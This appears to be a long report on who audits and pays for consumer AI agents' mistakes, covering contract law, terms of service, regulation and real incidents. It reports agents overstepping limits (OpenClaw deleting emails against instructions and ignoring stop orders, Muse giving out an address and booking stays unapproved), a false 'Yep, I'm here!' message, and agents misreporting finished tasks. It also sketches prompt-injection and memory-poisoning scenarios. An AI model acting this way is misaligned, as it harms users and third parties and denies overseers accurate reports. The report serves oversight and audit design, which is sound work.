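If the payment rules don't help, the user might still argue that there was no valid contract to buy the shoes. US law makes this argument difficult. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and allows such programs to form binding contracts. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* says 52 states and territories have adopted it. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also upholds contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

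The model law does let a customer cancel a mistaken purchase if the shop didn't follow an error-checking procedure that the two had agreed on and that would have stopped the purchase. Consumer Reports gives the example of an agreed spending limit for the customer's agent. A mandate might count as such a procedure. If the shop had accepted a $140 order without checking the limits, the user would have a good argument for cancelling. For the $96 shoes, the shop made all the checks it was supposed to make.

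The same law also lets an individual cancel an order made by mistake through a shop's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. The rule is meant for someone who types 11 instead of 1, and it probably doesn't cover a mistake by the customer's own software. Most shops also give a chance to correct mistakes by showing a review page before payment, though an agent can click through it in a second.

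Consumer Reports adds that responsibility is especially unclear when an agent uses the customer's own login. If a separate company acted for the customer under its own identity, it could legally be the customer's agent and owe a duty of reasonable care. Most consumer agents today fall between these two cases, since a company runs them but the shop sees only the customer.

European law may protect the user better. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025), a commentary by a trainee lawyer in Paris, argues that a purchase binds the user only if the agent stayed within its authority. If the agent exceeded clear instructions, the user generally doesn't have to honour the purchase, unless the shop had good reason to believe the agent had permission. The user could then have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Rida expects the EU's new digital identity wallets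 to help by carrying statements that a shop can verify, such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y".

By this reasoning, the shirt purchase would not bind the user, but the shoe purchase probably would, since the shoes cost less than $100. A European with the wrong shoes could instead rely on a much older rule, which lets EU consumers return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. A shop therefore can't normally sell ordinary running shoes online as non-returnable. US federal law gives consumers no such general right.

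### Who should bear the loss?

The case for leaving the loss with users is that they chose the agent, wrote the request and enjoy the convenience. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to set sensible limits, and some would blame the agent for shoes they didn't like. This argument is persuasive when the user approved a screen that clearly showed "size 8, final sale", but much less so when the agent misread a receipt the user never saw.

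Agent providers are in the best position to prevent such mistakes. They can improve the model, show the size on the approval screen, or make the agent avoid final sales unless the user agrees. They can also spread the cost. In a hypothetical case where 1 in 500 purchases is a complete loss of $96, refunding every loss would cost about 19 cents per purchase. A large provider could add that to the subscription price, but the volunteers behind an open-source agent could not. A provider that had to pay for every mistake might also ask for so many approvals that users stopped reading them.

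The shop in the example did nothing wrong, since it sent what the signed order described. If shops had to pay in such cases, they would risk a loss on every final sale to an agent and have another reason to block agents. But a shop should bear the loss if it accepts an order outside the mandate, or hides its return policy where an agent is likely to miss it. Shops already absorb much of the cost of online card fraud, so they have some experience of pricing this kind of risk.

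Card issuers have staff and procedures to handle disputes, and customers already know to call them. Issuers can also refuse a suspicious payment before the money moves, but they can do very little when an agent orders the wrong size. An issuer that refunded every such mistake would pass the cost on to all its cardholders, including those who have never used an agent. American Express can limit that cost by covering only registered agents, and it may be able to press their providers to improve.

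The fairest rule is that whoever could have caught the mistake pays for it. Card issuers would cover payments by thieves and attackers, as they mostly do now, and shops would cover orders they accepted outside a mandate. Providers would pay when the agent didn't do what the user asked, and users would pay when it did but they regretted the purchase. For the $96 shoes, the provider would pay if the user had given the right size. If the user hadn't, who pays would depend on whether the approval screen showed the size the agent guessed.

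Both answers depend on records the provider keeps. A provider that expected to pay whenever its log showed a mistake would have a reason to keep a worse log. The rule would therefore also need to make a provider lose the dispute if it can't produce the conversation and the approval screen.

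## What has gone wrong so far, and did the records settle it?

The dispute over the $96 shoes is a made-up example, but real users have had similar disputes. The best documented involve Muse, probably because millions of people installed it within weeks. In most of them, the user could still show what the agent had written. The remaining disagreement was usually about what the user had allowed or where the agent had got its information.

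### A keyboard buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He reviews consumer technology and treated the sale as an experiment, according to Sataua (2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). He entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies (Arntz, 2026, *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*).

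Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard, agreed to a poor price, gave the buyer the address when asked and arranged a visit. The buyer drove for half an hour to get there, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. Robb was out, but when the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. The buyer waited about 20 minutes, then left without the keyboard.

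Muse did not tell Robb about the deal or the visit. He found out only after a stranger came to his home late at night.

The messages to the buyer survived, so nobody disputes what Muse wrote. Robb and Meta then examined the agent's activity together. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, a permission that covered a reply template containing his address. Meta's David Singleton said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or inviting anyone to his building.

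These records settled what Muse did and which permission it used, but not whether Robb had agreed to it, because that depends on the wording of the prompt when he chose "Allow Always". A saved copy of the prompt would show whether it mentioned his address or in-person visits. Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which suggests the old wording was easy to misunderstand.

Meta's finding about privacy controls also doesn't explain two of Muse's mistakes. The first is its false reply, "Yep, I'm here!", which a monitor would let through if it checked only whether the user had authorised the message. The second is that Muse never told Robb that someone was coming. To investigate that, Meta would have to look for a notification that Muse should have sent but didn't.

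Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, but in this case the buyer had a separate copy of the conversation and good reason to complain.

### Did Muse read a columnist's messages?

Jason Aten, the Inc. columnist whose complaint about Muse came up earlier, was discussing the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host, when Muse sent an unprompted notification. It suggested that the conversation would make a good column and offered to do the research. As TechRadar quotes him, it also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages. When he asked how it had seen them, Muse replied that it had been syncing notifications from his device.

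Meta denied that Muse had read messages without permission, as reported in IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that Muse for Mac can read messages only if the user switches on both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector. Singleton added that macOS asks the user to confirm Full Disk Access in the system settings, and that the app then restarts. He thought that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around the Mac's protections, and that Muse had simply given Aten a wrong explanation. Aten says that Full Disk Access was off at the time.

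In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), the independent developer Manton Reece describes testing part of Meta's argument. He added code to his own Mac app to open the database where Apple's Messages stores conversations, and the Mac blocked this because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to make his app control another program that did have that access, the Mac displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably can't read the database without permission, but that it is very hard to establish afterwards what went wrong.

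Both Stone's statement and Reece's tests concern stored messages. An agent can also read messages from the screen or notifications. In November, Reuters worked with staff from the AI Now Institute and the encrypted messaging app Signal to see how Muse could read Signal messages. On a Mac, Muse used Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools, according to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026).

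This doesn't prove that Muse read Aten's messages the same way two months earlier. Aten would probably have had to grant it other permissions, and the app may have changed since. But it means Meta could be right about the database while Aten is also right that Full Disk Access was off. Muse's explanation about notifications could also be partly true, although Singleton and Reece dismissed it.

A log of how each piece of text reached Muse would have settled the matter. An entry might show that the Mac app sent the words "column ready for Monday" at 10:42 and whether it got them from the database, a notification or a screenshot. Muse's session logs may contain such entries. The Mac's own record of app permissions would also help, but it mainly shows the current settings. If someone had changed a permission since Muse sent the notification, the record might not show the earlier setting.

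### Bank balances in a chat about fishing

Meta's employees test Muse and report problems on internal message boards. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen of these posts for its investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026).

While one employee was chatting with Muse about the weather for a fishing trip, it added, unprompted, that the user had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee posted the message internally. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the Reuters findings, describes balances that didn't belong to the employees who saw them. Others said Muse told them about childcare enquiries they had never sent and grocery orders they had never placed. One said it offered to message the seller of a coffee table in a conversation that wasn't theirs.

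The chat proves that Muse displayed the two balances, but not where they came from. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was showing people someone else's data or making it up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team thought it was more likely making it up. Muse has built-in instructions to contact users between sessions, and it seemed to respond by inventing messages, often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Meta called the cases isolated and said it had fixed many of the hallucinations. It also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

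Meta could test this explanation by searching for both figures in the financial data that Muse has received. Both would have to appear in the same user's data, because one could match by chance. Suppose 10 million users had each connected an account at both companies, with balances spread evenly below $10,000. That range contains a million possible amounts, counting cents, so a single invented figure would match about ten users. The chance that two invented figures would match the same user is about 1 in 100,000.

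If the search found no match, Muse probably didn't take the balances from another user's account. It could still have repeated something from its training data, which would be harder to rule out. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that Meta uses people's interactions with Muse for training by default.

An outside investigator may now be able to ask for such evidence. On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse profiles its users and may have shown them other people's details. The announcement did not name the other states. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Knudsen has demanded every document on how Meta uses Muse users' data and given the company 30 days to respond.

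Security flaws are another possible cause of leaks between users. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta found flaws in the software meant to isolate users' virtual machines, and that its engineers worked nights and weekends to fix them. Outside researchers later found a serious weakness in the Mac app, which Meta has patched. Neither discovery shows that the balances came from a real account.

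### A Signal reminder and an Airbnb booking

Other employees' complaints were easier to check. One woman had Muse on her personal phone, and it reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. She wrote that she definitely hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) takes its title from her internal post about it.

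A colleague looked at the permissions and found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. Reuters and its partners then got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone through the same permission, but their requests failed on an iPhone. This is strong evidence of how Muse read the message, even though nobody published a log from the woman's phone. It doesn't show whether the app ever requested her consent. To show that, Meta would need a record of the setup screens she saw and what she tapped.

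Another employee said that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The employee could quickly check whether the booking was real, since Airbnb would list it and the card issuer would have a charge. The same check would expose an invented grocery order, because the shop would have no record of it. But neither Airbnb nor the card issuer could show whether the employee had approved the stay. Only Meta is likely to have a record of that, and the published accounts don't include one.

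### An inbox cleared against instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails in bulk without her approval. She had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. When she saw the deletions, she used her phone to tell it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there.

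Yue posted screenshots of the conversation, including her orders to stop. They settled the main question because they made it clear that the agent had acted without the approval she had asked for. The mailbox could also show which emails had moved to the trash or the archive.

The records did not fully settle why the agent deleted the emails. Yue said her inbox was too large for the model to process at once, so OpenClaw replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. But when she confronted the agent, it said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. If the instruction was missing while the agent was deleting emails, the agent's explanation was wrong.

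The session files that OpenClaw saved could show which explanation is right. If they include the summary, Yue could check whether it contained her instruction. A log of only the deletions would make it look as if the agent had disobeyed her. If the log also recorded the model's input for each deletion, an auditor could see whether the software had removed the instruction.

A permission that let OpenClaw read her mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox whatever the summary contained.

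### When the cause is something the agent read

None of these accounts attributes the problem to an attacker. Attacks are harder to audit because a successful prompt injection leaves a log that looks normal. Suppose an agent opens a message at 9:11 a.m., and a sentence in it causes the agent to email a bank statement to an unfamiliar address at 9:14. The log shows a valid access token, permission to send and a standing approval for routine email. Every field is correct, and the email is in the sent folder, so reconciling the log with the folder finds nothing missing.

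Several other causes could produce the same entry. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at what came before it:

| Cause | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| The user wanted the email sent | A request for it in the conversation |
| The agent misunderstood | A request for something else |
| Planted text | An email, page or file telling the agent to send it |
| The provider's own instructions | A built-in prompt that set the agent working |
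| The agent made it up | No text that explains the action |

The fourth row comes from Muse, whose built-in prompts may have led it to invent messages. An auditor who saw only the user's chat would miss this possible cause, because Meta, not the user, wrote those prompts.

An agent can read a suspicious instruction and ignore it, so finding one doesn't prove that it caused the action. The provider could test this by replaying the task in a closed-off copy of the user's environment, with and without the suspicious message, repeating each version because agents don't behave identically every time. If the agent sent the statement in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in none of 20 without it, the message would almost certainly be the cause. The test requires the same version of the model and everything else the agent had read, which is a strong reason to log both.

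Planted text may also have entered the agent's memory long before it caused any harm. An agent that reads a fake note on Monday, such as "the user's accountant has a new address", might save it and use it on Friday. Friday's log would show only that the agent consulted its memory file. The auditor could trace the note back to the attacker only if each memory was recorded with its source and date.

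A reference and a fingerprint may be enough for an email in the user's mailbox, but a web page is controlled by whoever runs the site. An attacker can remove an instruction from the page as soon as the agent has followed it, or show it only to visitors that look like agents. The fingerprint would then show that the page had changed, but nobody could recover the earlier text. The log therefore needs to include a copy of any page the agent reads shortly before it sends or buys something, even though copies take up storage and reduce privacy.

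Even a complete copy of a conversation may not show whether someone meant to manipulate the agent. Robb's buyer got a home address by asking for it, as buyers normally do, but a burglar could have sent the same question. A search for hidden commands would find nothing in either conversation. Requiring the seller's approval before the agent gives anyone the address is safer.

### Why a handful of cases can't give a failure rate

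These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. If one in every thousand downloads led to a serious mistake, there would be more than 10,000 incidents, far more than journalists could investigate. But most users might also have had no serious problem. Nobody has published the number of tasks Muse completed correctly over the same period, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which is true.

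The people who reported these incidents are also unusual. Robb reviews technology, Aten writes a column and Yue studies AI safety. They knew what an agent should do and had an audience to tell when it did something else. An ordinary user may not notice that an agent has read an old medical letter, or may assume that a strange email was their own mistake. On the other hand, journalists have more reason to write about a stranger at the door than about an agent that books a dentist's appointment correctly.

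Some reports contain too little detail to investigate. The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) reports that Muse sent unsolicited emails and tried to sabotage another app that the same user was building. The article may be accurate, but it doesn't name the user, give a date or describe any records, so readers can't check the claims.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira, Chris Wendler and colleagues looked for such failures more systematically. They gave agents built with OpenClaw their own email accounts, files and access to a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, some trying to cause trouble, and the team described eleven cases in detail. Several times, an agent reported finishing a task when it had not. One agent reset its email program to get rid of a secret and claimed success, but the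 message containing it was still on the mail company's server. Anyone who compared the agent's report with the mailbox would have seen the discrepancy.

That study is good evidence that agents misreport what they have done, but its eleven cases don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for problems and chose which ones to describe. The attack tests by Trajectory Labs did produce rates, but only for staged attacks on coding agents, so they can't show how often a shopping agent buys something its user didn't approve.

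To measure that, an auditor could draw a random sample of an agent's emails, orders and posts, and check each one against the user's request, the permissions and the platform's record. By a common statistical rule, if an auditor checks 300 actions and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below the 1 in 500 assumed in the earlier illustration, the auditor would need about 1,500 checks without an error. The auditor would also need a second sample, drawn from the platforms' records, to catch actions missing from the log.

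## Who is supposed to review the agent's actions, and does anyone?

The user, the agent provider, the account platform, a regulator or an outside tester could each review part of what an agent does. Checking even a sample of its actions takes time and access to records that several companies hold. Most of the written duties to review fall on the user, although the companies have most of the evidence.

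### The user, under the terms of service

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, make users responsible for what dots and similar features do and share on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes "reviewing actions and communications". If an agent makes a mistake with a payment, the user must raise it promptly with the bank or payment provider. OpenAI added the clause on agents around the time it launched dots, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the change to 30 September 2026.

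The clause leaves some room for judgment, since a reminder to buy milk needs less oversight than a letter to a landlord. But it gives OpenAI an easy answer to complaints, because a user who missed a mistake will struggle to show that their oversight was appropriate.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on the user's behalf. Anthropic warns that these actions may not work as the user intended, and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. This is good advice for a draft, but if Claude sends an email without asking first, the user can check it only after the recipient has received it.

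Anthropic also limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The user agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of Claude. If Claude sent the neighbours a false accusation about the landlord and the landlord sued Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay. Some countries' laws override such clauses.

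Who is liable for an agent's mistakes can therefore depend heavily on where the user lives. Meta will be liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the US, according to Politico's comparison of the terms in both countries, reported in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026). UK law probably explains part of the difference. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer under a contract must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty through the contract's terms.

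Users can see their own accounts, the approval prompts and whatever history the provider shows them. They usually can't see how the monitor reached its decisions, or whether the same mistake affected many other users. It is unclear how many users ever open an agent's log.

### The agent provider

In their terms' clauses on agents' actions, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to check what an agent did. OpenAI reserves the right to review the outside apps that connect to ChatGPT but accepts no obligation to.

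Providers review some material for their own purposes. Anthropic's safety review flags conversations to help it detect harmful content and enforce its policies, and the company may train on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out of training. This kind of review mostly looks for misuse, so an email offering a plumber the wrong day probably wouldn't trigger it.

A provider may investigate an agent's actions if a complaint attracts enough public attention. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Matt Robb posted screenshots of Muse inviting a buyer to his home, the story spread, and Meta was investigating within days. Meta's launch announcement doesn't describe how an ordinary user could get a similar investigation or what evidence Meta would share afterwards.

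In *EqualAI CEO*, Miriam Vogel (2026), who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argues that providers should decide before launch who investigates an agent's unauthorised actions, who can stop them and how users get compensation. EqualAI took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an invented company. The company's audit trails were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done, its contracts with suppliers didn't cover agents' errors, and everyone had assumed that someone else was responsible for oversight. The exercise can't show how common these gaps are in real companies.

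Privacy limits what a provider can review. Google restricts when developers' staff may read Gmail messages, and Meta plans to encrypt Muse's virtual machines so that even Meta can't access them. A provider that keeps these privacy commitments depends more on users to find the agent's mistakes and share the evidence.

### The account platform

Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's shop, and argued that agents must be transparent because this protects "a service provider's right to monitor AI agents". That right doesn't oblige Amazon to monitor them, and although Amazon wants to restrict agents that make shopping worse or erode customers' trust, it doesn't promise to look for mistaken orders, such as two water filters instead of one.

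Platforms can spot faults that affect many customers at once, but their review often ends with a decision about whether to let the agent in. Vogel writes that in October 2026 large financial institutions reported finding personal agents working in online accounts, and that one agent had called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't allow unvetted outside agents in, and Schwab's chief executive said the company was blocking unauthorised ones. White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had willingly shared their data.

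Platforms may also hold users responsible for their agents. The terms of Moltbook, Meta's social network for AI agents, make people solely responsible for what their agents do and fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

### Binding laws

Several laws already apply to companies that provide agents, but they do little to make anyone review individual actions.

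| Law | Who has the duty | Does it make anyone review a wrongly sent email? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging rules | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | No, for most consumer agents |
| EU and UK data protection law | The company responsible for the personal data | No, but people can request a copy of their data |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies selling to US consumers | Only if the company acted deceptively or unfairly |
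| US state laws on frontier AI | Developers of the most powerful models | No |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and professional users must generally keep those logs for at least six months. But "high-risk" mainly covers AI in regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Answering a landlord or buying a water filter isn't on the list. An agent that helps someone apply for jobs probably isn't either, because the list covers systems that select applicants.

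The logging duty isn't in force yet even for those systems. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

People who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users under the Act. Someone who used an agent to sell an old keyboard would normally be exempt, but not a trader who used it to run a shop. The exemption covers only users, but the provider of an ordinary consumer agent has no duty under Article 12 anyway.

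Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University issue brief, that laws based on lists of risky uses are a poor fit for agents. An agent with continuing access to someone's accounts can cause harm that no listed category covers, for instance by choosing a more expensive product because it earns the provider a commission.

Another part of the AI Act may help the people an agent contacts. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. In the EU, the rule could apply to a long negotiation between an agent and a buyer like Robb's. It is less clear whether the rule covers a single email.

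### Asking for a copy of the log

Data protection law is more useful to someone investigating an agent. In the EU and the UK, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. A user could request an action log that the app doesn't let them download. The friend who wrote about a divorce could also ask Meta whether Muse had stored anything about it, although Meta would first have to find the friend's data in its users' files.

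In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Finnish bank customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, but not usually which employees had done so. By the same reasoning, an agent provider might have to reveal when its software consulted someone's messages, which a sent folder doesn't show.

The right applies only to data that exists, so a company doesn't have to create a better log. It can also withhold details to protect other people. If Meta encrypts Muse's data with a key that only the user holds, it may be unable to produce a readable copy. In the US, no general federal law gives consumers this right, though California and some other states have their own versions.

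Users themselves usually have no duty to answer such requests, because data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities. But in 2003 the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, mentioning that one had injured her foot. A user whose agent publicly posts a friend's medical news could therefore have duties under that law, even if the user never meant to share the news.

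### What US law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its AI cases have mostly targeted exaggerated marketing, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. For example, it brought a case against DoNotPay for overstating the abilities of its "AI lawyer". The FTC could also act against false claims about audit logs. Meta advertises a "complete audit trail", so if Muse regularly sent emails that were missing from it, the FTC would have a good argument that Meta had deceived its users.

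The FTC can also demand internal records and compare a provider's log with a platform's. States can investigate too, as the Montana attorney general's demand for Meta's documents shows. But regulators are unlikely to investigate over one landlord's email.

State laws on frontier AI (the most powerful models) require incident reports but set a very high threshold. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers events such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from what it calls catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent's mistaken purchase would fall far below that damage threshold. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on severe incidents.

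Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a separate reporting duty for consumer agents. Companies would have to tell the FTC about unauthorised actions, financial damage and major, harmful departures from a user's instructions, and report more serious cases sooner. The duty could cover cases like Summer Yue's, in which OpenClaw deleted her emails against her instructions. However, a company could report only the incidents it noticed or heard about.

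Vogel notes that California also bars companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But a person suing the provider would still have to show why it was at fault.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the FTC and prohibit them from letting agents benefit the provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues pointed out that it would direct NIST, the US standards body, to develop ways of verifying agents but would not require registered companies to use them.

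### Advice from the UK, Singapore and NIST

Much of what governments published about agents in 2026 is voluntary. In March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, told businesses that they are as responsible for what their AI agents do as for what their staff do. It advised them to monitor their agents and fix problems quickly. The advice isn't binding, but the authority can fine companies that break the underlying consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The advice fits a shop's refund bot better than an agent that works for the customer, though a company such as Meta also owes duties to the consumers who use its service.

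The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published its early thinking on agents in January. It emphasised that organisations remain responsible for complying with data protection law when they develop or use agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has a voluntary framework specifically for agents. Its advice, quoted by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes limiting each agent's tools to the minimum and tracking each agent's behaviour so that it is clear who is accountable for it. An individual choosing between Muse and dots can't write this advice into a contract, as a business could.

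NIST, whose standards are generally voluntary for companies, launched an initiative on agents in February 2026. In its first paper, NIST asks whether existing standards for signing in and granting permissions could also cover agents. An answer could help platforms tell agents from users, but the paper doesn't give consumers a right to a log of an agent's actions.

### The Singapore Consensus divides the work

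Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give more specific advice on auditing in the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, which came out of a meeting of AI safety experts in May. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its companion report on agents recommends dividing the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** build the logging system. It should capture what the agent received, which tools it used and with what details, what happened, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Developers should also build interfaces that let users inspect what the agent did for them.
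- **Deployers**, who put the agent into use, adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs from tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts.
- **Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents** keeps the records consistent across all of them.

Meta both develops and deploys Muse, so it would be responsible for nearly all of this work. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a home computer is arguably its deployer, and would have to protect the logs from tampering and respond to the alerts, which few people who want help with their email could do.

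Bengio and colleagues credit an earlier OpenAI paper with the idea of an action ledger, a list that lets users audit an agent without approving every step. OpenAI's terms require users of dots to review "actions and communications", and they would need such a list to do so.

Bengio and colleagues are too optimistic about consumer agents when they write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails. The binding law they quote, Article 12 of the AI Act, doesn't cover most of these agents and doesn't explicitly require logs to be tamper-evident. People from four leading AI companies contributed to the report, but that doesn't commit the companies to following it.

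### Did the agent act for the user or for its provider?

An agent can follow every instruction and still serve its provider's interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that books a more expensive hotel belonging to a partner company, without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. They also cite Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which recommends and buys products. Users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising influences its choices.

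One proposal would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, similar to a lawyer's duty to put clients first. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence the agent and prevent it from steering users towards the company's own products against the users' interests. They could use the data they collected only for the user's task, unless the user agreed to other uses. In sensitive areas such as finance, the agent would need the user's consent before taking high-stakes actions.

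Current US law probably doesn't impose this duty. It treats software as a tool, so the software can't owe a duty, and the company would owe one under ordinary agency law only if the user directly controlled its actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so hotel bookings might not be covered at first.

An agent's disloyalty is hard to audit because the order history shows only what the agent bought. The auditor also needs to see the options the agent rejected and any commission the provider earned. Users would rarely notice the disloyalty, and each would lose too little to justify suing, so Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think private lawsuits would be enough.

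Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, works on the same problem with Stanford researchers in a project called Loyal Agents, which includes finding ways to test whether an agent acts for the consumer. This is harder than testing a washing machine, because people disagree about what they want. One user may want the cheapest water filter, while another would pay $10 more for one that lasts longer. A tester could still give an agent a clear preference, then check whether it buys something worse when the seller pays the agent's provider a commission.

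### Bug bounties and outside tests

Providers pay outsiders to find some kinds of fault. Meta ran a private bug bounty programme for Muse before launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September 2026. According to Sheasha, the maximum reward for a valid report is $300,000. Meta deserves credit for this, because rewards of that size can attract skilled researchers who might otherwise sell what they find.

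But bounty programmes are for finding security flaws. When Muse told Robb's buyer "Yep, I'm here!", no attacker was involved, so a report of the message might not have qualified. The programme OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers attacks on its agents, but required a prompt injection to work at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for confirming an attack, but it would exclude one that worked once in 500 attempts.

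Independent researchers and journalists find other problems. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, found the flaw in Muse's Mac app that could have let malware hijack the agent. Vogel also describes a tester of Instinct, another personal AI assistant, who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. Anyone can repeat that test by disconnecting an agent and watching for signs that it still has access.

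Public indexes compare what companies disclose about their agents. The AI Agent Index's entry on Perplexity's Comet describes testing for prompt injection but lists "None found" under methods of containing the agent. "None found" means the researchers found no public information about containment, so Comet may still have some. An index can embarrass a company into publishing more, but its researchers don't see users' logs and can't check whether Comet sent the right email.

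Providers' terms also restrict outside testers. Anthropic forbids people from using its consumer services through bots or scripts without its permission or an API key, and from bypassing its protective measures. It has good reasons to stop attackers and copycats, but doing the roughly 1,500 checks needed to show an error rate below 1 in 500 by hand would be slow. Platforms can also suspend test accounts that break their rules on automation.

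Tests with invented accounts avoid some privacy problems but may miss what happens in an inbox with 20 years of messages. Real users could donate their logs, but these would include messages from people who hadn't agreed to share them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. That may help them study Instagram but probably doesn't give them access to the logs of a personal agent such as Muse.

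The available figures suggest that problems often take a long time to surface. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. Half took at least 70 days to come to light, which is longer than many users have to return a purchase or dispute a charge. Security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The record covers only incidents that became public, so it can't show how quickly companies find the problems they keep private.

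### Who should carry the duty?

**The user** knows what the agent was supposed to do. If the agent replies "Tuesday is fine" when the user has a dentist's appointment that day, only the user can tell that the reply is wrong. Making users responsible also discourages them from giving an agent access to everything and never checking what it does. But users see only part of the evidence and get tired of checking. Axios reports that Meta's own executives worry about people approving requests reflexively. Making users responsible also does little for other people affected by an agent's mistakes, such as a buyer who drives half an hour to pick up a keyboard when the seller isn't home.

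**The provider** earns money from the agent, has a record of the conversation and can fix a fault for every user at once. If thousands of people cancel orders within minutes of an agent placing them, the provider can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The main objection to the provider as reviewer is that it would be judging its own product, with a financial reason to blame the user's instructions. A thorough review could also require its staff to read private messages. For open-source agents, there may be no company to review what the agent did.

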